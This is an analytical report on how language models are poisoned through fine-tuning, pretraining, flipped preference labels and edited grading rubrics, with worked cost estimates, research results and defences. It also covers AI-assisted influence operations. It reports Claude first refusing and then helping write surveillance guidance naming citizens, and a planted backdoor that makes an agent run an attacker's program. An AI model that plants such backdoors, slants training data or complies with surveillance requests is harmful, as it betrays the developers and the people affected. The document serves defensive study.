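Developers' reports are a biased sample, because a company can only see what happens on its own service. Someone who fine-tunes an open model on a private computer will not appear in them. Some operators move to such models when a company blocks them, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi also went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and OpenAI says the network behind it used DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. Developers' reports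 are good evidence that operators can do without special labelled data, but weaker evidence that nobody uses it.

### Whether labelled data adds much to a good chatbot

There is a good case that labelled data hardly matters here, because any capable chatbot already writes convincing falsehoods. In the *Science* study, the newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points without any training aimed at persuasion, while the two open models moved them by about 9.6 points with the reward model's help. Newer systems are probably more persuasive still, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

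Ohlberg notes that Chinese companies have few employees who can write well in foreign languages, and that language models ease the shortage. Ordinary chatbots seem to be enough for many languages, so the need to write in a local language is a weaker reason to collect special data than it once was. The Bengali stories are one example. In another, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect. Labelled examples would still help with languages that general models handle badly, but those languages have fewer readers to influence.

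Personal data makes an argument only slightly more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues gave chatbots participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, education, ideology and party. This increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points. The Malaysian platform's census and voter records were probably more useful for deciding which constituencies should see messages about race or religion than for wording those messages.

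Labels on people can do serious harm without persuading anyone. Police can use a list of exiles who oppose their government to choose whom to threaten. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude first refused to produce a surveillance report, but after another prompt it helped write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and monitoring of their movements.

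Measured persuasion is the only item on this list that an ordinary chatbot does not supply. It is most useful to an operator who has to rely on an open model, because a reward model improves open models the most and no company can close the operator's account. But a message that is a third more persuasive achieves little if only 57 people see it. In the Rybar batch, the least-viewed post came from an account with 827 followers and the most-viewed from one with more than 600,000. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

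Operators also have trouble measuring whether they have persuaded anyone. The Malaysian platform tracked likes and views that its own fake accounts had generated, so a reward model trained on those numbers would learn which posts the fake accounts had been set to like.

A political party or company with a popular chatbot would have neither problem, because it could hold thousands of real conversations a day, ask users afterwards what they thought, and train on the answers. If labelled data comes to matter much for political persuasion, it will probably matter first for organisations like these, and some of that persuasion would be legal. An operator without such a chatbot could instead try to plant favoured claims in someone else's model by poisoning its training data.

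### Restricting access to sensitive datasets

Researchers who make a sensitive dataset can publish all of it, share it only with people they have vetted, or release it in stages while they watch for misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code and aggregated results but withheld the raw conversations, citing participants' privacy. Withholding the conversations also keeps the data used to train the reward model from anyone who wants to build another. But they published the full instructions they gave the chatbots, including the prompt asking for facts and evidence, which was about as effective as the reward model and which anyone can copy.

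Withholding the conversations also makes defensive research harder. Another team can check the published statistics but cannot use the conversations to train a detector for persuasive replies that contain false claims. It could ask for access or pay perhaps $100,000 for new conversations. A university group working on disinformation in a smaller language may not have that money, whereas a large AI company can study its own users' conversations. Nobody seems to have measured how much this hinders detection research.

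Releasing a trained detector without its data does not solve the problem, because anyone who can run the detector without limit can use its scores to choose between drafts. The charity could instead keep the detector on its own server, limit how many messages each user can check, and watch for people who submit many versions of the same message. Outside researchers could then test the detector but still could not inspect the labels, and inspecting labels is often how they discover that annotators have misunderstood a dialect or a joke.

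Anthropic published a sample of the 70 fake news sites in the French agency's network and made the full list of sites and accounts available separately. Vanderbilt instead put the GoLaxy documents online for everyone, so Ohlberg and the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab could study them independently. The documents show how one propaganda system worked and whom it targeted, and its intended targets probably learned more from them than other propagandists did.

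Restricting a dataset makes most sense when it would be hard to replace and would help an attacker more than a chatbot already does. Detailed measurements of what changes people's minds might meet both conditions. A collection of ordinary false news stories probably does not, since a propagandist can generate thousands of new ones in an afternoon. Researchers building detectors, however, need examples that people actually posted. Data that identifies dissidents or private citizens should stay restricted regardless, because publishing it could endanger them.

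## How poisoned example answers change a model

In experiments, researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models by adding between ten and a few hundred poisoned examples to the training data. The number an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset, so ordering more data gives a buyer little protection. But the researchers added the poisoned examples themselves, and nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker has got any into a commercial labelled dataset.

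### Who could do it, and why

Suppose the developer of the legal model now orders 100,000 demonstrations, each a tenant's question with a lawyer's answer. A large letting agency wants the finished chatbot to take its side. The agency could pay one of the lawyers to slant some answers, or use a stolen password to log in as a manager at the vendor and edit answers in the database. If the developer also uses free datasets from the internet, the agency could add slanted answers to one of those and hope the developer downloads it.

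The bribed lawyer can write only a few answers a day, and a reviewer may read them. Someone with a manager's login can alter answers that have already passed review, though the software may log the changes. A contributor to a public dataset can spend as long as they like on the wording but cannot control who uses the dataset. Research papers usually simplify these differences. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), for example, assumes an outside data provider who supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data and cannot change the model, the training settings or users' later prompts.

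Some attackers only want to make the model worse. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this general damage from backdoors, which cause particular misbehaviour when a trigger appears and otherwise leave performance intact. General damage is hard to hide because it lowers the model's scores on the developer's tests. The letting agency would prefer a backdoor that makes the chatbot side with the landlord whenever a tenant names the agency. It might also accept biased content on one subject, such as an advertisement for its own mediation service in every answer about deposits. That needs no special trigger, because any question about deposits would produce the advertisement.

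### How a few consistent examples create a hidden rule

Suppose 100 example answers name an agency and favor it, while thousands of otherwise similar ones never mention it and follow the law. The agency's name is then the best predictor of a slanted answer, so training teaches the model to link the two. The honest examples do little to weaken that link because the name doesn't appear in them. Ordinary tests don't include the name either, so the model passes them.

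Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain this with a simple regression model. In a simplified version, q is how much the slant depends on the type of question, and t is how much it depends on the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both the question type and the trigger, so these examples establish only that q + t = 1, and any split between q and t would fit. Clean examples contain the same type of question without the trigger and show no slant, so q = 0 and t = 1. The clean examples therefore help the model to link the slant to the trigger rather than to the type of question.

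Their experiments fit this account. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the planted behaviour (answering in German) never appeared. After they mixed in 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and never on prompts without it. A reviewer would have seen nothing odd in the poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model told to speak German.

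In another experiment, adding clean examples raised the effect of 600 poisoned ones from 8.1% to 71.9%. A developer that tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With a Google model, the effect was 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7% with 100.

Researchers usually report two figures for a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it behaves normally. If the chatbot sides with the agency on 180 of 200 test questions that name it, and answers 995 of 1,000 other questions properly, the attack success rate is 90% and clean accuracy is 99.5%. The attacker wants both to be high. (Some papers use "clean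 accuracy" for the score on an ordinary test of ability instead.)

### An early demonstration with correct labels

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of poisoning in instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written out as instructions. They tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters (weights) on about 5,000 examples of judging whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. With 100 poisoned examples, a model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts as positive if they contained a chosen phrase, across 13 tasks that were not in its training data. Its ordinary accuracy did not change.

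Those 100 examples had wrong labels, which a careful reviewer could have caught. With 100 correctly labelled examples, the rate was lower, at 55.6%, but a reviewer would have had no labels to correct. The letting agency could similarly submit only real disputes in which it was legally right. Every answer would be legally correct, but the model might still learn that the agency always wins.

### Why the number matters more than the share

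Earlier studies of pretraining, the first stage of training on ordinary text, usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they train on so much text that even a small percentage is a lot to supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

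The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter for each size, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each setup three times.

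The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which puts the poisoned share at 0.00016%. For the smallest model, trained at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more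 from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to labelled data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones required. They fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

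Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.034%). According to the paper, other formulas could fit the same results, so this one only summarises these runs.

The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched the model's answers to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. In the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

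Ability tests did not help detect the poisoning. One poisoned Llama model answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 95% before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%, so the drop came from the ordinary fine-tuning data rather than the poison.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after the model was trained on about 100,000 clean examples. But developers normally shuffle their data, so poisoned examples would keep appearing until the end of training unless the developers finished with a separate clean stage.

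The researchers also tried training directly against the planted behaviour. With GPT-3.5-turbo, training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%. This would be harder in practice, because the researchers knew what they had planted. The developer of the legal model wouldn't know to write examples in which the letting agency loses.

Other backdoors have survived later training better. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor planted through instruction data that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through a complete training process. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then used clean demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement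 learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was something ordinary requests might contain. The figure had been 92.0% after the first clean stage, so the later stages made no real difference. When the trigger was an unusual string, the figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach an agent new skills without correcting a false rule it has already learned.

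### Biased content without a trigger

Poisoning can also tie the unwanted content to a type of task. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) showed that poisoning a small part of a model's fine-tuning data can insert chosen content into its answers. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri et al., 2026) tested the idea more systematically on 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters.

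Each training set had 1,000 honest examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of a creative writing task, such as composing a poem from a title. The poisoned texts mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person. An attack counted as successful if a new text also mentioned that item or, in half of the designs, anything else in the same category.

On the poem task, the average success rate across all models and designs was 38.8%. With the best design for each, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, and the highest reached 91.5%. The content turned up in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard ability tests changed by one percentage point on average. The table gives the conditions that mattered most. Its rows cover different sets of models and designs, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

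| What varied | Less successful | More successful |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in each poisoned text | One: 26.0% | Five: 57.7% |
| Length of the text | 1,000 words: 11.4% | 100 words: 33.7% |
| Text the model learned to predict | Prompts and answers: 17.7% | Answers only: 38.6% |
| Weights that training changed | All of them: 4.7% | A small added set: 43.1% |

The last row limits how widely the headline result applies. LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights, is cheap and popular with smaller organisations. A developer that updates the whole model may be at much less risk. But Sun and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, and Souly and colleagues found that lower rates require more poisoned examples, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

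The third row shows that training only on the answers roughly doubled the success of poisoning. This creates a trade-off for defenders, because Zhang and colleagues found that the same setting made it harder for the supplier of a tampered model to recover a customer's private prompts.

Ten examples would probably achieve less in the legal dataset. In PoisonForge, all the examples of the poisoned task were poisoned, so the dataset contained no clean poems. The legal dataset would contain thousands of honest answers about deposits alongside the letting agency's plugs. The fixed words in PoisonForge's poisoned texts were also in capital letters, which a human reviewer might well notice. Average success on the two other writing tasks was 22.0% and 12.3%. Sun and colleagues did not test tasks that restrict the form of the answer.

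### Larger models and more complex behaviour

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues' success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues found the same tendency when they made models misjudge texts, but when they tried to ruin a model's answers on every kind of task, their largest model was less affected than their smallest. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship. The largest model in these studies whose size has been published had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models probably have, so the constant number may not hold for those.

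It is also unclear how much poison is needed to plant a complicated behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model write gibberish with 250 documents does not prove that the same number could teach a leading model to steal data. Hu and colleagues have since planted a dangerous action, but their best results took about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. With the smallest amount they tested, about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked some of the time. Both figures are for pretraining text, and it is still unknown how many demonstrations would plant the same behaviour during fine-tuning.

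### How hard it is to get into a commercial dataset

Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they describe the feasibility of this as "less well studied". Hu and colleagues assume that such data is "usually privately curated and safe". This simplification is reasonable for an experiment about web text, but it is optimistic for an industry in which hundreds of freelancers may work on one project.

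Getting hired does not seem to be the main obstacle. 凤凰网's translated feature describes a Mercor annotator who had an interview with an AI, signed a contract and agreed to a background check. For a later job, her onboarding call was scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed. A qualified lawyer working for the letting agency could probably pass the same checks.

Getting onto the right project would be harder, since vendors hide the buyer's name. Staying on it would also be harder. The annotator's first project stopped two days after she started. Each task also took several hours. If a slanted legal answer takes two hours, a lawyer working 40 hours a week needs five weeks to write 100 of them. The agency could bribe several lawyers, but each is another person who might report it. An account stolen from a manager would avoid most of these problems, so it is probably the greater danger.

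### What has happened outside the laboratory

The closest thing to a real case is an anonymous contractor's account of their own sabotage, quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, said they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response and at other times chose at random without paying attention. The sabotage was an attempt to cause general damage through false preference labels, not to plant a backdoor. The contractor doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too, and no company has confirmed the account.

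The incidents that writers usually cite as poisoning involve public text and images or live conversations, not data that a developer has bought from a vendor. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users quickly corrupted in 2016, along with manipulation of Wikipedia and the public image collection LAION. It also lists the Russian-linked Pravda network, which puts propaganda where AI developers may collect it. A campaign called Poison Fountain has openly attempted sabotage of public web data since January 2026. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to pick up.

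According to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, none of the analyst reports and surveys the company checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that commercial datasets are clean, because a successful backdoor passes ordinary tests and a developer that found one would have little reason to tell its customers.

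## How false preference labels change a model

An attacker who cannot write or edit any answers can still change a model by reversing the recorded choices in preference pairs. Scattered reversals do little harm because the honest labels outnumber them. Reversals concentrated on one topic can teach a model the opposite of what most annotators preferred on that topic, even if the reversals make up a tiny part of the dataset. The evidence comes mostly from small models, and the most efficient attacks require knowledge of the buyer's model that an annotator would rarely have.

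### How rankings become behaviour

Suppose a lawyer has to choose between response A, which asks the tenant which country they live in, and response B, which cites a law straight away. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward, r, and makes the chance that an annotator prefers A depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

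P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the chance of A being picked is 50%, and if A's reward is 2.20 higher, it is 90%. The formula also works in reverse. If nine lawyers in ten pick A, the odds are 9 to 1, and the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 9 (the log-odds), which is 2.20.

A reward model learns to score answers so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the chatbot from becoming too different from its starting version. With this method, a false label affects the chatbot only through the scores.

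Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. For any set of rewards, a known formula gives the best possible chatbot under the penalty. DPO rearranges that formula so that the chatbot's own probabilities take the place of the reward:

r(A) = β × ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) + c

p(A) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives response A, p₀(A) is the probability that its starting version gave it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant c is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. If β is 1, training on labels split 9 to 1 in favour of A pushes the chatbot to make the ratio of A's probability to B's nine times what it was at the start.

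### Why 150 labels can matter more than 10,000

If every pair in the legal dataset set an answer like A against an answer like B, and lawyers chose A in 90% of the 100,000 pairs, A would have 90,000 votes. If careless annotators then reversed a random 10% of the labels, A would lose 9,000 votes and gain 1,000 from B, leaving it with 82%. The log-odds would fall from 2.20 to 1.52, so the model would still rank A above B, but by a smaller margin. Random reversals could not change the order unless they affected at least half of all labels.

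The letting agency cares about one topic, such as cleaning charges, which appears in 200 of the pairs. Lawyers chose A in 180 of these and B in 20. If the agency reverses 150 of the 180 labels favouring A, the split becomes 30 to 170 and the log-odds of A fall to −1.73. The model then learns to prefer B on cleaning charges by nearly six to one.

| Change | Labels reversed | Share of dataset | Split, A to B | Log-odds |
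|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 90,000 to 10,000 | 2.20 |
| Random, on all topics | 10,000 | 10% | 82,000 to 18,000 | 1.52 |
| Chosen, on one topic | 150 | 0.15% | 30 to 170 on that topic | −1.73 on that topic |

Reversing just 81 labels would have given B a majority on the topic. The sabotage probably made little difference if the contractor quoted by Cox spread it over many topics.

The example assumes that the model learns about cleaning charges separately from other topics. A real reward model generalises across topics, so the other 99,800 pairs would move it back towards A to some extent. But *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses labels only on a chosen topic, and reports that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

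The harder part of the attack may be getting access to the right pairs. A lawyer who labels 300 pairs drawn at random would see, on average, fewer than one about cleaning charges. A specialist who receives all the questions on that topic could carry out the attack alone, as could someone with a manager's login.

Users can also supply false preferences if a developer trains on their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested this with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned. The planted content appeared in about 5% of the model's open-ended answers, and the model's general test scores did not measurably change.

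### Corrupting the reward model and corrupting the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how much of the effect of poisoned data persists through the two stages of training. They simulated an annotator who wanted a chatbot to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. They used about 42,500 public preference pairs on harmlessness and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

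Poisoning 212 of the pairs (0.5%) was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73% before poisoning, so it gave the harmful response the higher score more often than not. Without the trigger, it scored the safer response higher 74.5% of the time, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

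Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot took ten times as many poisoned pairs, about 5% of the total, for both model sizes. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker kept to one harmful topic or the reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one. In the legal dataset, 5% would be 5,000 pairs, or about 1,700 hours of a lawyer's work.

The gap exists partly because the attacker does not control the second stage, in which the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. A corrupted reward model therefore has little effect until the chatbot happens to produce the kind of answer the reward model wrongly favours. Poisoning more prompts makes that more likely. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that this kind of training tolerates false labels because it already has to work when annotators disagree, though they did not test this explanation. Even assuming that the developer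 used the same prompts in both stages and did not check for malicious labels, they thought that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the experiment with DPO, which has no second stage, on the same data and three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they chose pairs at random, they still needed to poison 4 to 5% of them, so DPO was not clearly more vulnerable to random poisoning than the older method. When they used a copy of the model trained on clean data to choose the most influential pairs, poisoning 0.5% had a similar effect. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the Llama model's answers scored 3.42 with 0.5% of pairs poisoned this way and 2.93 with 5% poisoned at random.

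An annotator would find it hard to choose pairs this well, because they would need to know which model the buyer will train and have something close to a copy of it. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models. The attack also depended on a trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues reversed labels without changing the prompts, they had to poison 25% of the data, using well-chosen pairs, to match the effect of poisoning a random 50%.

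A trigger probably helps so much because no honest pair contains it. Without one, the attacker has to supply more false labels than there are honest labels on similar pairs. That is feasible for a single topic such as cleaning charges, but changing a model's behaviour in general would take a very large number of false labels.

### Choosing which labels to reverse

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse labels in a fixed dataset, not add pairs or edit responses. The attacker knows the list of numbers, called features, that the model uses to represent each response, and wants training to produce a particular target model with as few reversals as possible.

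The analysis depends on a simplified form of DPO. Each preference pair pushes the model's weights in some direction during training, and in this simplified form, reversing the pair's label changes that push by a fixed amount, whatever the weights are at the time. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible reversal in advance. The attacker must then find a small set of reversals whose effects add up to the desired change, which is computationally hard in general.

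The same property sets a minimum cost:

number of reversals ≥ g / (2β)

Here g measures how strongly the honest data would push the model away from the attacker's target, and each reversal can cancel at most 2β of g. If g were 30 and β were 0.1, the attacker would need at least 150 reversals. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can reach the target. These conditions are easier to meet when the pairs differ greatly, because the effects of the reversals then point in different directions and add up to less. A developer could in principle use the conditions to certify that a dataset is safe, but each certificate would cover only one target, and failing to meet the conditions would not mean that an attack exists.

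Researchers tested two search methods on a public dataset of human preferences. In the main comparison, they reversed seven of 50 pairs and used each method to find which seven reversals would produce the resulting model, without giving it the answer. Both methods found all seven, one in 0.7 seconds and the other in about 1/7,000 of a second. On a measure of the difference in choice probabilities, the attacked model after retraining was 0.224 from the clean model and about 0.012 from the target.

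These results show that the mathematics works, but not that seven labels could redirect a chatbot. Seven in 50 is 14% of the data, and a solution was certain to exist because the researchers had built the target from a known one. The model was a simple formula on top of a frozen language model's features, and it wrote no text. In other runs, the distance to the target hardly changed even when a method picked many wrong labels, so the 0.012 figure is weak evidence of precise control. In ordinary neural networks, the effect of reversing a label changes during training, and the paper's guarantees no longer hold.

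Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) published a theoretical analysis of this kind of attack, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, six months before Yang and colleagues published what they call the first. They found that many different sets of reversed labels can produce the same reward model, so an attacker can pick the one that reverses the fewest labels. This reduces the number of reversals most when the dataset has far more pairs than the reward model has features. A large order like the legal dataset gives the attacker many sets to choose from. This analysis is also idealised, since it assumes that the attacker sees all the labels and can adjust them by fractions.

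### Why adding false pairs costs more

Some attackers, such as contributors to a public dataset, can add pairs but cannot change existing ones. They need more false votes than an attacker who can reverse labels, because each reversal removes an honest vote as well as adding a false one. In the cleaning-charges example, the 180 honest votes for A would remain. Giving B a majority would take 161 new pairs, compared with 81 reversals. Matching the effect of the 150 reversals would take 1,000 new pairs in favour of B, for a split of 180 to 1,020.

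*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how adding false pairs affects both reward-model training and DPO. It gives a number of added pairs that is always enough to produce the attacker's target. This number grows in proportion to the existing dataset, so the attack may need more false pairs when the developer has more honest data.

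Nika and colleagues prove that a number of false pairs that scales with the dataset is sufficient for the attack, but fewer might be enough. Later papers sometimes overstate this result. Yang and colleagues, for example, write that the attacker needs that many pairs. Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum for DPO, but the formula subtracts the size of the existing dataset, so for a large dataset the minimum can fall to zero and be uninformative. If the honest data already favour the attacker's target, the attacker needs no false pairs.

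They also find that DPO tends to resist attacks better than reward-model training when the target is very different from the starting model. This is consistent with the results of Pathmanathan and colleagues, whose attacker reversed labels and used a trigger, but it means neither method is safer against every attack.

### How honest disagreement hides malicious labels

False preferences are harder to identify than false answers about the law, where another lawyer can point out the error, because a false preference is often only a choice that most people would not have made. In Rando and Tramèr's data, a reward model trained without any poison agreed with the annotators 73% of the time, which was close to the best anyone had achieved. Checking the labels against even this model would therefore have flagged more than a quarter of the honest ones as mistakes.

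In the legal dataset, lawyers honestly chose B about 10,000 times. The agency's reversals raise that to 10,150, which nobody would notice in the total. The reversals are obvious in the votes on cleaning charges, where B's share rises from 10% to 85%, but a reviewer has to think of counting those votes separately. Even then, there could be an innocent explanation, such as a batch that went to lawyers who usually act for landlords. A saboteur asked about one label can say that A was too long, which may be hard to disprove.

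Yang and colleagues point out that much of the research on unreliable labels assumes errors are random. A method that copes with 10,000 random errors may fail against 150 chosen by an attacker. Researchers have begun to develop versions of DPO designed to resist deliberate label reversals, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

### Whether rubrics and automatic graders solve the problem

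Many developers now have a language model compare responses, using a rubric that tells it what to look for. This removes the annotator who could reverse labels, but it gives great influence to anyone who can edit the rubric. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested an editor who could change only the rubric's wording and could try out changes on small samples of the questions. The edited rubric had to do at least as well as the original on a sample from the benchmark the developer uses for checking. The table shows the largest effects they found, measured as the share of comparisons in which the grading model agreed with the reference labels.

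| Quality judged | Questions | Original rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Developer's benchmark | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| Helpfulness | Attacker's target | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | Developer's benchmark | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Harmlessness | Attacker's target | 82.6% | 54.7% |

Harmful edits to a rubric can look like improvements. One rubric gave more weight to brevity, and a model trained on the resulting labels gave one-word answers to questions that needed a short explanation. Another rubric described saying little as the safest choice, and the trained model refused harmless requests. In the legal project, labellers following the instruction "prefer answers that keep to the question asked" would mark down every reply that first asks which country the tenant lives in, even though the instruction sounds sensible.

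Models trained on labels from the edited rubrics won only 24 to 43% of comparisons with models trained on labels from the original ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that restoring the original rubric does not repair a model already trained on the bad labels. The usual precautions helped only a little. A majority vote of three grading models reduced the loss on helpfulness from 9.5 points to 5.8, but the loss on harmlessness only from 27.9 to 25.7. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark did not reduce the harmlessness loss.

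Some of this can happen without an attacker. When Ding and colleagues had a model rewrite the helpfulness rubric without aiming to cause harm, agreement on the target questions fell from 61.9% to 57.2%. An investigator who finds a bad rubric may not be able to tell whether anyone made it bad on purpose.

A grader that runs as a program, such as one that checks whether code works, depends less on opinion, but it can still contain mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters against deliberately faulty graders and measured its true performance with an exact one. For the same amount of error, graders that were too lenient did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that were too strict. This is probably because a model can learn to collect an undeserved reward repeatedly, whereas a strict grader only withholds some rewards the model has earned. A saboteur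 would therefore do more damage by making a grader accept a certain kind of bad answer than by making it reject good ones. A correct grader does not remove every risk, because *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that about 200 poisoned prompts were enough to plant a backdoor in a model during this kind of training, regardless of the dataset's size.

The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that developers should treat the rubric, the annotation process and the grading model's training data as equally critical to security. A rubric is short enough for a lawyer to read in a few minutes, but reading it may not be enough to catch a harmful edit. Human judges who compared the original and edited rubrics, without knowing which was which, tended to prefer the edited ones.

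## How poisoned data is found and its effect limited

Developers can look for poisoning by checking the annotators, the finished dataset and the trained model, and can train in ways that limit the effect of a few bad examples. These defences catch crude attacks, but most fail against an attacker who knows how they work. The ones with a mathematical guarantee either apply only to simplified models or would multiply the cost of a chatbot.

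| Defence | What goes in | What comes out | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator checks | One person's labels, and other people's labels for some of the same items | A reliability score | Honest work on everything except one topic |
| Dataset filters | The whole dataset | A smaller dataset | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |
| Robust training | The dataset and a guess at the number of false labels | A model that false labels affect less | More false labels than the guess, or better-placed ones |
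| Partition voting | The dataset, split into groups | Many models that vote | More poisoned examples than the margin allows |
| Backdoor scans | The finished model, usually with its weights | Suspected triggers | Training that hides the trigger from the scan |
| Further clean training | The finished model and clean examples | A model with a weaker backdoor, or none | Backdoors that the clean examples leave untouched |

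### Checking the annotators

Vendors often mix questions with known answers, called gold questions, into an annotator's work and drop people who get too many wrong. Gold questions take effort to write, so a vendor has a limited stock and shows the same ones to many people. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) showed that colluding workers can use this repetition to work out which questions are gold. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Checco et al.) describes a version of the attack in which a browser plug-in shares information through a server, and the most common countermeasures do not stop it. A lone saboteur may not need to identify the gold questions. If they are about deposits and repairs, a lawyer who reverses labels only on cleaning charges will get them all right.

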